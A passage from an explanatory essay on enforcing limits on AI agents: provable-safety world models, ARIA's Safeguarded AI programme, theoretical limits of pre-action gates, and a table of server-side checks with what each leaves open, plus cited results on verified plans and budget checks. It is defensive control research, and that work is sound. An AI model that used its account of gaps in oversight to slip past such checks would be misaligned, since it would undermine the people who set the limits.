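The world model may be the harder part, because it has to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, be conservative. This works for a bridge because engineers can bound the load. A conservative model for the email assistant would have to include the possibility that any recipient forwards any message to anyone, so hardly any useful email would be provably harmless. A less conservative model would permit more emails, but the proof would then depend on assumptions about people that nobody can verify. The proposal looks much more promising for power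 grids and software than for email.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. In late 2025 it cancelled the part that would have funded a dedicated machine-learning research team. ARIA (2025) explains that leading AI models were improving so fast that it expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive without its help. Nora Ammann has since become director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* update, the programme is now expanding its mathematical tools and shifting its applications toward cybersecurity. Cybersecurity seems a sensible choice, since software follows exact rules and its specifications can often be precise. Better models can make proofs and specifications easier to write, but people still have to decide whether a specification describes what they want.

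### Impossible in principle or only unsolved

Some limits will remain however good AI becomes. Ray proves that a gate that acts before irreversible calls, and never interferes with compliant behavior, can enforce only rules whose violation shows up after finitely many steps. Such a gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation might still come and the gate can't take the payment back. An engineer can instead require the assistant to confirm each payment before making another, which a gate can enforce.

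A gate also can't distinguish two cases that give it the same input. If the same email is harmless in one and harmful in the other, no rule can separate them without more information. Predicting what a program will do is also unsolvable in general, but an engineer often doesn't need to solve that problem. A program that runs on a machine with no network connection can't send email, whatever its code does.

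The other obstacles are unsolved but could be overcome. Nobody has proved that it is impossible to define a useful distance between messages for a particular task, or to build a much better detector of personal data. Models of consequences may become good enough for narrow jobs such as processing refunds. However, a better detector would still make errors, and a guarantee about its score is a guarantee about harm only to the extent that the score matches the actual harm.

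### Where hard limits do apply

Hard limits work for an agent where a server controls the effect and can check the condition exactly.

| Limit | What the server checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Daily spending cap | Amount already spent plus the new payment | Whether the purchase makes sense |
| Revoked access | One stored bit | Effects of earlier actions |
| Approved recipients | Address against a list | What the message contains |
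| No network for code | Connection attempts | Damage inside the sandbox |
| Approval before deletion | A recorded decision by the user | Whether the user read the request |

The server has to update such a counter and approve the payment as a single operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous payments could each pass the check and together exceed the cap.

Exact rules don't have to make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that deterministic checks on tool calls can raise the share of completed tasks, because some of the blocked calls would have corrupted records without an error message and made the task impossible to finish. The gate that blocked 78% of calls in Ray's experiment relied on a fallible judge rather than exact rules.

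A blocked agent also needs a way to choose its next step. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a structured plan, and software verifies it against the rules before the agent calls any tool. During the task, the verified plan restricts what the agent may do and guides it when a call is blocked. Across several benchmarks, no run violated the specified policies, and the average task success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. These results are strong, but they cover only rules that someone has been able to write down.

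Pandya and colleagues' shopping experiment shows how a fixed check can enforce a limit while a learned model chooses how to meet it. An agent had to bring a cart below a budget of $50 by removing at most five items. The learned filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the small model it was built from succeeded from five. A checkout server that refuses any total above $50 would have prevented overspending in all eight, with one comparison and no training, but it couldn't have chosen which items to remove.
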